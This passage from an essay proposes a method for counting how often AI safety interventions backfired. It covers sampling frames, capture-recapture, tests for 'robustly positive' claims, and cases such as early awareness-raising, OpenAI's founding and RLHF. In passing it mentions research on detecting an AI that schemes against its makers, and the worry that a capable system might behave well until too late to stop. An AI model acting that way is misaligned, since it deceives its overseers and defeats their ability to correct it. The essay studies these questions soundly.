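- Preventing AI from taking over may make it easier for a group of humans to do so, which might be worse.
- Trying to control AI systems may make them hostile.
- AI systems may themselves matter morally, which would make some ways of controlling them harmful.
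- Weak or misleading safety work may give false reassurance.
- As the field grows and becomes more professional, it may lose integrity and good judgment.
- Safety work may speed up AI through its techniques, its recruits, its funding or the attention it attracts.

These are ways of doing harm, and a single entry can cover many interventions. His last entry includes RLHF, research on the inner workings of models, tests of dangerous capabilities, and contributions "to varying extents" to the founding of all three companies. Schmied also included only the dangers he takes seriously. In a footnote he lists some that he left out, including the idea that stories about dangerous AI in the training text make models dangerous. DiGiovanni counts that among the harms that awareness-raising may have done, so the two lists differ. Schmied thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that AI safety has been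 good on balance, and says he holds that view very loosely. His list doesn't imply a rate of backfire, and he doesn't claim that it does.

Lists like this are still useful in a count. The people judging the sampled cases can check each one against Schmied's eight entries, which makes them less likely to miss a kind of harm. The lists also help test the count's sources. If the records being sampled never mention RLHF or Anthropic, something is wrong with the records. But one shouldn't add the famous failures to the sample by hand, because each one adds to both B and N and pushes the rate up.

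Selection can also favour success. Bergal supports her case with stories of what led people to work she thinks is high-impact. They name fellowships, retreats and university groups that helped. The collection leaves out people who went to the same retreats and then left the field or were put off by it.

### Laudan's list

Philosophers of science have argued over whether a list of failures can support a prediction. The pessimistic induction about scientific theories draws much of its support from twelve theories that Larry Laudan listed in 1981. *The Grand Pessimistic Induction* (Park, 2018) reproduces the list, which includes the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, the theory that heat is a fluid, and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Laudan meant these theories as counterexamples to the idea that a successful theory must be close to the truth. A chosen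 list is fine for that purpose, since a few counterexamples can refute a general rule, but the list became a problem when people used it to show what usually happens to theories.

Ludwig Fahrbach, Park and Moti Mizrahi have each objected that the list is a biased sample because its theories come from the distant past. Recent theories are far more numerous, and ones such as the germ theory of disease and special relativity have survived. Mizrahi also drew a random sample of theories from scientific reference works and reported that only a minority had been abandoned. Random sampling reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because people who compile a modern reference work know which theories lasted and may give them more room, and a recent theory has had less time to fail. Lists of AI safety organisations that exist today would similarly make the field look more successful than it has been,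 because they leave out organisations that closed.

Marc Lange added that theories turn over at different speeds in different fields. Physicists changed their theory of light four times in less than 120 years, while Ptolemy's astronomy went unchallenged for about 1,200. Suppose that nine of ten fields have kept the same theory for a century, and the tenth has replaced its theory ten times. Together they have held 20 theories and discarded ten, so half of all theories failed, yet nine of the ten current theories are in fields that have never discarded one. A count of interventions could mislead in the same way if most of the abandoned cases came from one area where change is frequent, such as companies' safety policies. Reporting the rate separately for each type of intervention would show whether this had happened.

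K. Brad Wray defended the pessimistic induction in 2013, but by 2015 critics had persuaded him that only recent theories bear on today's and that one shouldn't group theories from very different circumstances. Kyle Stanford had already made the argument about scientists rather than theories. He argued that past scientists failed to think of the theories we now hold, and that present ones are no better at thinking of what comes next. DiGiovanni's argument about considerations that nobody has thought of is similar. Stanford's version avoids the objection that today's theories are more successful than earlier ones, but he supports it with another list of chosen episodes, so it raises the same question about sampling.

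Even whether a theory counts as "discarded" depends on the unit we count. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory of light assumed an ether, and physicists dropped the ether but kept the mathematical structure in James Clerk Maxwell's theory. This is one failure if we count whole theories, but one failure and one success if we count their parts.

### Where to find the cases

A sampling frame is a list of cases, drawn up without regard to outcomes, from which a researcher can select. Geddes recommends identifying every case a claim should cover and choosing some at random if there are too many to study. No complete list of AI safety interventions exists, so researchers have to work with partial ones, and random sampling can't account for the cases missing from a list. William & Mary's *Case Selection Module*, a teaching guide, gives the example of a survey meant to measure opinion across a whole campus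 but sent only to three freshman dormitories.

Grant records may be the best starting point. Open Philanthropy published a database of its grants with dates and amounts, and most entries were made before anyone knew the result. But grant records omit work that companies, governments or volunteers paid for. Open Philanthropy's database includes the $30 million it gave OpenAI in 2017, but not the founding of OpenAI in 2015, which other backers financed. Grant records also include many small stipends, which would make up most of a simple random sample. If 400 of 500 entries were stipends, a sample of 50 would contain about 40 of them.

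Yearly reviews cover fewer items in more depth. Every December from 2016 to 2021, a writer known as Larks reviewed AI safety research and compared the organisations doing it. Since 2023, another group has published "shallow reviews" of technical research agendas. The earlier series advised donors, so it favours charities that needed money. The later one leaves out most policy and campaigning.

Career advice records what an influential adviser told people to do. The old pages, which web archives keep, are necessary because the adviser may revise the current ones after something goes wrong. 80,000 Hours is the obvious source. In its page *AI safety fieldbuilding*, it credits deliberate field-building with much of the field's growth, citing a survey by Coefficient Giving. Career advice is biased towards things people can do as a job, so a treaty proposal or an open letter may never appear in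 it.

That survey could also be a frame. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked people working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, for the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal reports the answers of 329 people in a table of 27 entries, which range from university groups (82 mentions) to individual authors and short courses, and even include the philanthropic arm of the failed crypto exchange FTX (seven mentions). But the entries are what people in the field remember gratefully, and Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants.

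A list of policies that took effect, with the arguments people made for each, is a better sampling frame than a list of proposals. Proposals are plentiful and well dated, and the White House received more than 10,000 comments when it asked in early 2025 what its AI Action Plan should contain. But most proposals never become policy, and a proposal that nobody adopted can hardly backfire. The list should also include company policies, such as the responsible scaling policies in which AI developers say what safeguards they will adopt as their models become more dangerous. *Have we already lost?* counts these among its reasons for pessimism, because many companies adopted weaker versions and Anthropic later loosened its own. That may show only that the policies failed to help, rather than that they backfired. A sampling frame would also include the policies that nobody is disappointed in.

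Forum posts record smaller projects. The archive *Building the field of AI safety*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes posts from 2023 to September 2026, on subjects ranging from the launch of a group in Bulgaria to a talent organisation that had raised $50 million. Some are announcements and others are retrospectives. Only the announcements can be sampled without selecting on outcome, because the organisers of a failed event may not write a retrospective, or may write a longer one. Choosing posts by votes would also select on outcome, as Ioannidis's use of citation counts may have done.

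Several sampling frames together will cover more interventions than any one of them. Whoever does the count should remove duplicates, note which frames contained each case, and check whether the backfire rate differs between frames. A large difference would suggest that the measured rate depends more on the choice of frame than on the field itself.

### Drawing the sample

With the frames chosen, the counter can follow these steps:

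1. Fix the dates. Decide in which years an intervention must have begun, and on what day the judging stops.
2. Write the inclusion rules before opening the records. They should say what counts as an attempt to reduce risks from AI, how large a case is, and what evidence of a confident recommendation is enough.
3. Apply the rules using only documents from before the outcome. It helps if the person doing this comes from outside the field and doesn't know which projects have a bad name.
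4. Number the eligible cases and pick from them with a random number generator, publishing the starting number so that others can repeat the draw. If one type of case dominates, draw separately from each type and correct for this when calculating the rate.
5. Log every exclusion with the rule that caused it. Do not replace a case because its records are thin, since people may have kept poor records of projects that went badly.
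6. Register the plan, meaning put a dated copy in a public archive before anyone judges an outcome. Report any later change as a change.

The stopping date in the first step can bias the count. Geddes describes a study of inflation in Chile by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that rival groups would eventually learn that pushing prices up was futile. His data ended in 1961 and seemed to support him, since inflation had fallen from 84 per cent in 1955 to 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961. But it rose again, and by the mid-1970s Chile had hyperinflation. A count of AI safety interventions has the same weakness if someone starts it in the week after a scandal and ends the data there. It is better to set the date by a rule, such as ten years after each intervention began, even though this excludes most of the recent ones.

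Geddes's exclusions are a good model for the log. She gave reasons for leaving out rich oil exporters, Communist countries, countries at civil war for more than a third of the period, and countries with fewer than a million people. Readers who disagree with an exclusion can put the countries back and run the comparison again.

### Estimating what the search missed

Two people who search separately can estimate how many cases they both missed by using capture-recapture, a method that comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If 60 per cent of the fish in a fair second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about 60 per cent of the fish in the lake.

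Say that one searcher finds 12 interventions, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. Six of the second searcher's ten were already on the first list, so the first searcher seems to find about 60 per cent of what is there, and 12 is 60 per cent of 20. With such small numbers this estimate tends to be slightly unreliable, and a standard correction gives

(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 19.4

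or about 19. Between them the searchers have 16 different cases, so they have probably missed about three. The standard error is about three as well, which means that a total of 25 would not be surprising.

The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. In AI safety this is rarely true, because people read the same posts. Schmied thanks DiGiovanni for two of the quotations in his list, and DiGiovanni had already gathered such material in his collection *Quotes*. If we treated the two lists as independent searches, we would find a large overlap and conclude that almost no cases were missing.

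That can make the estimate far too low. Suppose there are 40 interventions, of which 15 are famous and 25 obscure. One searcher finds ten famous cases and two obscure ones, and the other finds nine famous and one obscure. Even if each picks at random among the famous cases, they should have about 10 × 9 / 15 = 6 of them in common, and probably none of the obscure ones. The lists have 12 and 10 entries with six shared, as before, so the estimate is again 19, less than half the true number.

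Giving the searchers different sources, such as grant records for one and archived career advice for the other, helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the famous projects appear in both. The estimate can instead be too high if one searcher lists a fellowship, the other lists the grant that paid for it, and they don't notice that these are the same intervention. If they had matched four cases instead of six, the estimate would have risen to about 28. The searchers therefore need to agree on what counts as one intervention before they start.

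Missing cases can also distort the backfire rate, because interventions that end in disaster tend to become better known than dull successes. If four of the 40 interventions backfired and the searchers found 16, including all four, they would calculate a rate of 25 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent.

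## Who presented an intervention as robustly positive, and when

A random sample from grant records or yearly reviews will include many interventions that nobody called robustly positive. To decide which belong in N, a coder needs a rule for which claims qualify, and evidence that people made them before anyone knew the result.

### Five tests, from weak to strict

"Presented as robustly positive" could mean anything from a passing recommendation to a confident claim that no expert disputed. A coder can ask five questions, each more demanding than the last:

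1. Recommended: did someone urge other people to carry out, fund or join the intervention?
2. Positive in expectation: did its advocates say that they expected it to do more good than harm, after weighing each outcome by its likelihood?
3. Highly confident: did they say it was very unlikely to do harm? The coder has to fix a threshold beforehand, say 90 per cent, and list the phrases that count as reaching it.
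4. Good across assumptions: did they say it would do good whichever side was right about some disputed matter, such as whether AI will advance gradually or in a sudden jump?
5. Undisputed: did informed people look at it before the outcome was known, and did none of them object in writing that it might do harm?

These levels are ordered, and a case belongs to the highest level it meets, provided it also meets every level below. The lower levels suit a donor who wants to know how often proposals like the one she is considering go wrong, since most proposals claim only to be positive in expectation. The pessimistic induction requires cases from the upper levels, because it is about misplaced confidence.

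Whether an intervention passes the "undisputed" test depends on what other people did. Famous projects attract objections, while a small retreat attracts none because no outsider examined it, so the test requires that somebody did. The test also affects the backfire rate, because if critics are any good at spotting harm, excluding every case they criticised will exclude many of the backfires. The remaining backfires are the ones that surprised everyone, which are interesting but may be very few.

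The coder must also keep expected value apart from the chance of doing good. Suppose an advocate puts the odds of helping at 51 to 49, but the harm, if it came, would be 5 per cent larger than the benefit. With the benefit set at 1, the expected value is

0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 1.05 = −0.0045

so a project can be more likely to help than to hurt and still have a slightly negative expected value.

### Two definitions in one thread

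Ben, the commenter who challenged DiGiovanni's examples in *AMA*, is Ben West (username Ben_West). He for a time ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises the EA Global conferences, and later joined METR, which measures what AI models can do. He was attending those conferences by 2015, so he is partly speaking from memory.

On 3 July 2026 West asked, *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*? Philosophers call cluelessness "simple" when an act might have huge unforeseeable effects but there is no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. West's example is rescuing a child who turns out to be Hitler. Cluelessness is "complex" when there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. West wanted a case in which people's confidence interval was narrow and on one side of zero, then moved to a narrow interval on the other side after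 they learned of some consideration. He didn't think awareness-raising qualified, and guessed that most people involved had intervals that "comfortably straddled zero". This implies that someone considers a project robustly good only if the whole range of values they find plausible is above zero.

DiGiovanni replied on 9 July that he meant something different by "robust". He calls the verdict that an intervention is positive in expectation robust if it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice about how to allow for considerations one is unaware of. A person can hold such a verdict while admitting to a very wide interval. He thought it fair to say that most early advocates considered their work robustly positive in this sense.

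The two definitions can give opposite answers about the same campaign. In the example below, two imaginary advocates estimate the campaign's value in arbitrary units. The true value is what someone with full information would assign.

| | First advocate | Second advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the true value, using known considerations | −5 to +10 | +1 to +3 |
| Best estimate | +4 | +2 |
| Defensible adjustments for unknown considerations | −3 to +3 | −6 to +6 |
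| Estimate after adjustment | +1 to +7 | −4 to +8 |
| Robust on West's reading | No | Yes |
| Robust on DiGiovanni's reading | Yes | No |

The second advocate has worked carefully through everything she knows about and left the rest out of her interval, as people usually do when they estimate the effect of a grant.

The hard part is saying which adjustments are defensible. A user called RobertJones, who posted questions in the thread on behalf of the AI model Claude, raised this problem with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn contains coins with one grey side and one black, and for every coin biased towards grey there is another equally biased towards black. Joyce holds that if you draw a coin without knowing its bias, you should be exactly 50 per cent confident that it will land grey, because the possibilities are symmetrical. If unknown considerations were like this, they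 would cancel out, and a positive verdict based on the known considerations would stand.

DiGiovanni replied that you can have reason to think unknown considerations are lopsided without knowing any specific one. He also admitted that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities. He starts as an ordinary forecaster would and keeps several probability distributions whenever choosing among them seems arbitrary. Two careful people could disagree about when a choice is arbitrary, so a coder can't apply this mechanically.

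The coder only has to establish what the advocates thought, not whether they were right. But hardly anyone in 2014 wrote down how they had allowed for things they hadn't thought of. DiGiovanni takes such people to have believed that the unknowns didn't threaten their conclusion, whereas West takes them to have been unsure all along. The class includes almost everyone who passes the "positive in expectation" test if the coder counts silence as a claim of robustness, but almost nobody if the coder requires an interval above zero.

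The "good across assumptions" test is a compromise. It requires more than an optimistic best guess but not a reported interval, and advocates do sometimes write claims of this kind. It won't fully satisfy DiGiovanni, because an advocate can consider several rival assumptions and still ignore whatever is missing from all of them.

He also argued that when people move from a wide interval centred above zero to a wide one centred below it, the move is some evidence that their first verdict wasn't robust. That is true, but the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the move. An estimate that goes from +1, give or take 50, to −1, give or take 50, has barely changed, and the person who made it had already said that the sign was in doubt. DiGiovanni agreed that flips meeting West's standard would be the clearest evidence. He suggested one, the switch from beef to smaller animals, but West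 said he had known of this problem since a 2007 post by the writer Brian Tomasik, probably before he had heard of effective altruism.

### What the coder writes down

For each case the coder fills in seven fields:

- Claim: the advocate's own words, including the alternative to which they compared the intervention, if they named one.
- Speaker: who made the claim, and what they stood to gain from it.
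- Audience: the public, donors, colleagues or a private correspondent.
- Date: when the earliest dated version appeared.
- Strength: which of the tests the words pass, over what period the good was supposed to come, and whether any hedge concerned the chance of success or the chance of harm.
- Dissent: who objected, when, and what harm they predicted.
- Source: an archived copy of the document as it then stood.

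The date field needs care. West dates the phrase "attention hazard" to 2011, when Nick Bostrom's paper came out in a journal, but the same definition appears in a draft, Bostrom (2009), *Information Hazards*. A coder who used the 2011 date would wrongly conclude that the idea was unavailable to the organisers of a campaign launched in 2010.

Only records made at the time count, because people's memories of how sure they were tend to shift to fit what happened. West's memory of what someone told him about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the 2015 conference may well be accurate, but nobody can check the words or ask how sure the speaker was. Another commenter recalled on LessWrong that telling people about the risk had seemed, at first glance, to help safety more than it helped AI development, but was no longer sure that it had. Recollections like these are useful for finding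 documents, but they can't be used to fill in the strength field.

Private letters and emails written at the time can count even if they came out years later. The coder should note who released them and why, because parties to a lawsuit release what helps their case or what a court orders them to.

### Awareness-raising before 2015

"Raising awareness" covers many separate acts by different people, and the rule about units requires a separate record for each recommendation. Three examples are Bostrom's 2009 draft, his July 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and an April 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. *Diary of a Doomer*, a later memoir of arguing about AI risk, calls the April article the first loud attempt to warn the public. It also mentions Elon Musk's October 2014 remark about "summoning the demon".

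| Field | Bostrom's draft | Article by Hawking and others | *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Studying existential risks tends, on balance, to reduce them | Everyone should ask how to gain AI's benefits and avoid its risks | Building a base of supporters who take the future seriously does good in a wide range of scenarios |
| Speaker | A philosopher at an Oxford institute that studied such risks | Famous scientists | The same philosopher |
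| Audience | Academics | The general public | General readers, including possible donors |
| Date | 2009 | April 2014 | July 2014 |
| Strength | Hedged: "one likes to believe" | No claim about the effect of publicity | Claims breadth, gives no probability |
| Dissent | Bostrom's own, in the same paragraph | Holden Karnofsky, May 2012, on similar warnings | Holden Karnofsky, May 2012, on similar warnings |
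| Source | Dated draft in a web archive | The article as first published | First edition |
| Tests passed | Recommended (barely), positive in expectation | Recommended | Recommended, positive in expectation, good across assumptions |

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In the draft, Bostrom conceded that thinking about them might do more harm than good, because anyone who has a good idea is tempted to share it. He catalogued the ways true information can do harm, and expressly did not try to estimate how common or serious those harms were or how they compared with the benefits. The journal version, Bostrom (2011), *Information Hazards*, keeps the passage about existential risks. That passage supports West because its endorsement is very lukewarm, but it is about research and says little about publicity.

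The article passes only the weakest test. Its writers described their worries, above all that the long-term impact of AI depends on whether anyone can control it, and urged people to think about the issue. They didn't claim that warning the public would make AI safer, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to mention. If so, that would support DiGiovanni's argument, but a coder can't record an unstated assumption.

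The best evidence for Bostrom's view is in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, where he worries about doing harm by accident and advises readers to prefer work that makes a positive contribution across a wide range of scenarios. He therefore recommends strategic analysis and building a base of supporters that includes well-informed donors. His criterion is almost exactly this count's definition of "robustly positive". The book also has a known publication date, and Bostrom was one of the most influential advocates of the period.

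But in the preface Bostrom warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and that he has likely missed considerations that would overturn some or all of his conclusions. On a strict reading of the ladder, the book therefore fails "highly confident" and stops at the rung below, "positive in expectation". Yet it passes "good across assumptions", which should be harder. Because a case can fail one test and pass a supposedly harder one, the coder should record each test separately. I would count this case in the pessimistic induction, though a stricter coder would not. It also covers less than DiGiovanni's example, because Bostrom recommended recruiting a discerning group of supporters, not telling everybody that AI might kill them.

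The dissent field has stronger evidence than West's memory of a conference. In May 2012 Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that its arguments, if people accepted them, would in his view raise the risk of an AI catastrophe. He was a well-informed outsider writing under his own name, two years before *Superintelligence*. If the coder treats early awareness-raising as a single effort, none of the three documents can pass the "undisputed" test. If only objections to the particular document count, *Superintelligence* might pass, though its own preface is an objection of a sort.

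### OpenAI in 2015 and 2017

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Six days later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, published an essay asking whether AI should be open. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky, who by then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

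| Field | OpenAI's founding | Open Philanthropy's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A non-profit that shares its research widely is a good way to make AI benefit humanity | A board seat will help improve OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and the money alone would probably do good |
| Speaker | The founders, who would run it | A funder whose head was engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher, as the grant page disclosed |
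| Audience | The public and possible recruits | The public and other donors |
| Date | 11 December 2015 | March 2017 |
| Strength | Outcome uncertain, but goal and structure right | Expects benefits, gives no probability |
| Dissent | Alexander, 17 December 2015 | Alexander, 15 months earlier, about OpenAI and not the grant |
| Source | Announcement, and an interview from the same day | Archived grant page |
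| Tests passed | Recommended, positive in expectation | Recommended, positive in expectation |

In announcing OpenAI, its founders called the outcome uncertain and the work difficult, but they were talking about whether they would succeed. The announcement did not suggest that OpenAI itself might make things worse.

It still doesn't pass "good across assumptions", because the case for openness rested on one disputed assumption. In the interview, a journalist asked whether OpenAI would be handing its technology to a Dr Evil. Altman thought many AI systems were much more likely to hold back the occasional bad actor than a single system was to become vastly more powerful than all the rest. Alexander's essay disputed this. He allowed that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, openness would stop anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only advanced system. But if AI went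 very quickly from below human ability to far above it, and was hard to control, publishing the designs would let the most careless person in the world set the pace. He thought the second scenario was the real one. So within a week of OpenAI's founding, a public argument had identified the assumption that determined whether openness would help or harm.

The founders took the argument seriously. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research lead, discussed Alexander's essay in an email to Musk and others. He accepted the scenario and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk. In a May 2015 email, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The public announcement didn't make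 that case. A coder who read only public documents would miss one of the reasons for founding OpenAI and the assumption behind it, that AI was coming anyway.

According to its grant page, Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks at launch, particularly the emphasis on distributing AI widely, which it thought might either reduce or increase the risks. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It justified the grant mainly by the partnership, which was supposed to give Open Philanthropy a say in safety and governance, though a board seat may not bring much influence.

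So the intervention that critics cite most often as a backfire doesn't belong in the strict class, however much harm a coder decides it did. OpenAI's founders did not present it as good under a wide range of assumptions, and an informed critic had already explained when it would be bad. The billion dollars that OpenAI's backers pledged doesn't show that they were confident, because people also make large bets when they are unsure but the stakes are high. If coders inferred beliefs from budgets, they would classify every big project as a confident one.

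### Harms that people missed and harms that they underrated

A coder who finds recorded dissent can also ask whether anyone foresaw the particular harm. West thinks people usually did. Besides "attention hazard" and the conference remark, he mentioned Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. West would be surprised if Habryka hadn't considered the danger of attracting attention before starting it. West distinguished between getting better evidence about possibilities people had already considered and discovering one they had missed. As he understands it, DiGiovanni's case for suspending judgment requires the second.

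DiGiovanni replies that people had been only coarsely aware of such dangers. But in *Quotes*, his collection of recent remarks about backfire risks, he concedes that pretty much all of the effects were known before. He mainly complains there that nobody can weigh them precisely enough.

The trouble is that both of them can always find support. Almost every harm falls under some earlier warning if the warning is vague enough, and almost every harm involves some detail that nobody predicted. A rule has to settle the boundary before anyone looks at the cases. One workable version sorts each alleged harm into three groups:

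- Specific: someone had said who would act differently because of the intervention, and what they would do.
- Coarse: someone had warned of this general kind of harm, without saying that much.
- Unforeseen: nobody had written anything of the sort.

By this rule DiGiovanni is right about the attention hazard. Bostrom's definition covers any case in which drawing attention to a potent idea raises a risk, even if the idea is already public. But his explanation concerns adversaries looking for ways to do damage, such as one who learns from a public debate about viral attacks that viruses make promising weapons. The harm that DiGiovanni attributes to early warnings about AI came from people who shared the worry and then helped start companies. They weren't adversaries, so Bostrom's warning covers this harm only in general terms.

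Alexander warned that careless developers would build on the designs OpenAI published. But the main accusation against OpenAI today is that it sped up a race, and the company became much less open as its models improved. His warning is therefore at most a coarse warning about a race between companies that keep their designs secret. The coder has to match each warning to a particular alleged harm, because an early critic who was right that a project would go wrong may have been wrong about how. This is easy to overlook once the project is notorious.

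None of this shows how seriously people took a warning they had read. That would require an advocate's estimate of the danger from before the event, and such estimates are rare.

### When everyone hedges

They have become a little more common. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky listed 39 projects he wanted to see happen. He had joined Anthropic that year, and his wife is its president and a co-founder. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether people doing such work could be reasonably confident that it was beneficial. Karnofsky thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49, and said that the more considerations people discover, the more it will look like "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount.

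His example was research on detecting whether an AI is scheming against its makers. It might excite people so much that they abandon another approach that would have worked, make them think the problem is solved, or help a group of humans seize power with a more obedient AI. He also said that nearly everything in AI affects policy, and that nearly every policy centralises or decentralises power, either of which could be disastrous. Even so, he called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work in it. He therefore meets the "recommended" standard and arguably "positive in expectation", but no higher one, because he denied that he could be confident that the work would do more good than harm.

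The interview also shows why the strength field should include a period. Karnofsky was talking about effects on everyone who will ever live, and on that scale he would put even malaria nets close to 50/50. Wiblin suggested that some kinds of safety work might be at 60/40 if one looked back from 20 or 50 years ahead, and Karnofsky agreed that this becomes more reasonable as the scope gets smaller. Wiblin also used "60/40" in two ways, so a coder who recorded only the number would not know which he meant. In his question, it meant a 60 per cent chance of doing good and a 40 per cent chance of being neutral or harmful. Later he thought that by far the most likely outcome was that the work wouldn't matter at all, and his 60/40 applied only if it did.

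Another example is an Anthropic employee who works on making the company's models more capable. The employee wrote on LessWrong that this work reduces existential risk on balance, but has around a 25 per cent chance of being "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful". The other 75 per cent presumably includes outcomes in which the work makes no difference. Even if it did good in all of them, the good would have to be more than a third as large as the harm for the work to be beneficial on balance. The employee was explaining a choice of job and may not have been recommending it to anyone. If so, the comment fails the weakest test but passes the next one up.

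If every advocate in the sample hedges like this, no case passes the "highly confident" test. N and B are then both zero, and the backfire rate, B/N, is undefined.

On one reading, the pessimistic induction doesn't apply here, because its premise is that people were confident and wrong, and nobody was confident. If a hundred people each said that their project had a 25 per cent chance of doing great harm, and 25 of the projects did, they judged the risk accurately. The past failures would be a reason to trust such people's estimates rather than discount them.

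On the opposite reading, the hedging itself is the important finding. If Karnofsky can't get much above 50 per cent after thinking about AI risk for so long, he has conceded much of DiGiovanni's argument, even without a list of reversals. DiGiovanni made a related point to West. He wrote that sharp reversals are hard to find among people who try to improve the far future because even those who reject his conclusion generally agree that they should be very uncertain, and this is what one would expect if they were clueless.

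I think the first reading is correct about the induction. The second may be correct about cluelessness, but it relies on the advocates' own doubts, not on the history of failures. The class would also be empty if the advocates were merely modest, or belonged to a community that admires careful hedging, so we can't use its emptiness to tell these explanations apart. West granted that a failure to find past sign flips doesn't mean there won't be any in the future.

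Before accepting that the class is empty, though, the coder should check where the sample came from. People who write forum posts are rewarded for expressing doubt, while those who write fundraising pages, petitions and career advice have less reason to express it. Karnofsky said he would argue with almost everyone who is convinced that their work is definitely positive, so he evidently thinks such people exist. Some claims near the top of the ladder are easy to find. Richard Ngo has written that only two parts of AI safety seem robustly good to him, the mathematical theory of intelligent agents and research on the inner workings of models. He isn't sure whether RLHF, tests of AI systems or nearly all governance work are good even in expectation. A researcher arguing with him thought that any part of the field, including those two, had at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse.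 Another commenter, replying to DiGiovanni, suggested that stopping AI development suffers least from unawareness because it changes the world least. It is too early to judge any of these claims, but if the coder records them now, with their dates and any dissent, a later coder won't have to reconstruct them.

When the strict class is small or empty, analysts will be tempted to use the larger "recommended" class and still call its members robustly positive. A critic could then claim that a third of robustly positive interventions backfired, even though most of their advocates had said they might. A defender could bias the count the other way by finding a minor hedge for every project that went badly and using it to exclude the project. Publishing the number of cases that pass each test, with the quotation used to classify each case, makes both kinds of bias easy to spot.

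## Deciding whether an intervention backfired

A coder who has put an intervention into N must next decide whether it also belongs in B. AI safety interventions rarely have a control group, so the coder has to estimate what would have happened otherwise:

effect = V(actual world, up to date T) − V(baseline world, up to date T)

V is a score for how well things went, and the intervention's sign is the sign of the difference.

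### Four choices behind every verdict

Two people can agree on all the facts about an intervention and still give opposite verdicts, because the formula leaves four things open:

- Outcome: what V measures. It could be the chance of a catastrophe, the date at which dangerous AI arrives, or how well people can control AI systems of a given ability.
- Baseline: the alternative world. Perhaps nobody does the work, somebody else does it a year later, or the same people do something different.
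- Date: when the judging stops, and whether V covers only what has happened by then or also a forecast of what will follow.
- Values: how V weighs one kind of good against another, such as a lower risk of extinction against an earlier cure for a disease.

A commenter on *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's history of safety research at the AI companies, gave an example of the last choice. The commenter wrote that most people who worry about advanced AI also want it to cure cancer and end poverty, and will accept some risk for those benefits. They would see both harm and benefit in an intervention that brings AI forward by a year, while someone who cares almost entirely about extinction would see only the harm.

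The coder should write down all four choices before reading about the outcome, since knowing the outcome makes it look foreseeable. If sensible people would choose differently, the coder should give a separate verdict for each option.

### Five codes

With the choices fixed, each case gets one of five sign verdicts:

- Positive: the actual world did better than the baseline world.
- Negative: it did worse. If people had expected a positive sign, this is a backfire.
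- No effect: the difference is smaller than a threshold that the coder set beforehand.
- Contested: the relevant events have happened, but informed judges who use the same outcome, baseline, date and values still disagree about the sign.
- Too early: the sign depends mostly on events that haven't happened by the chosen date.

The coder should record "contested" only when judges make the same choices, such as what to compare a project with, and still disagree. Otherwise, nearly every project would count as contested. If one judge compares a project with doing nothing and another compares it with the best alternative, both may be right, and the coder should record two verdicts.

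An intervention that simply failed is easy to mistake for one that backfired. A researcher who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team before ChatGPT wrote, in reply to Ngo, that he had studied what goes wrong when training pushes a system too hard towards an imperfect measure. He no longer believes his original account of how that work would help make AI safe, but he is confident that it didn't make AI more capable. If he is right on both counts, the work would be coded "no effect".

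An intervention's benefit can also shrink. The smaller benefit is still positive compared with doing nothing, and is negative only if the baseline is a better use of the same people's time.

An advocate's change of mind is evidence of what the advocate believes, but only indirect evidence of what the intervention did. Geoffrey Irving helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, then left the companies for a government institute. In the explanation Ngo quotes, Irving wrote that safety work inside the companies both improves safety and speeds up AI, and that he thinks the arguments for doing it are correct in many cases, though he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". A coder who took his departure as an admission of harm would misread him. It would also be a mistake to treat an advocate's loyalty to a project as proof that it worked.

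### RLHF as a first step

RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a good test case for the codes because its supporters and critics have argued about its effects in unusual detail. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, defends it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). His defence sets out the reasoning, but he published it in January 2023, so it can't show how confidently he recommended RLHF in 2017.

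Christiano thought the simplest workable way to make AI safe was for people to judge an AI's actions and train it to take the ones they judged well. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't reliably evaluate actions they don't understand, and a capable system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. In the longer term, he hoped for methods that help people judge better, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them.

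Those methods also rely on training a model from scarce, expensive human judgments. Around 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that this was impractical, so they had no interest in the deeper problems that would come after it. RLHF was meant to show that it could work. Christiano gives several other benefits:

- Researchers can test predictions about how RLHF will fail only if somebody has built it.
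- It is hard to persuade anyone to work on the next problem while models still have plenty of ordinary faults that RLHF would fix.
- Turning a theoretical proposal into working software teaches skills that later safety methods will need, even if they are quite different.

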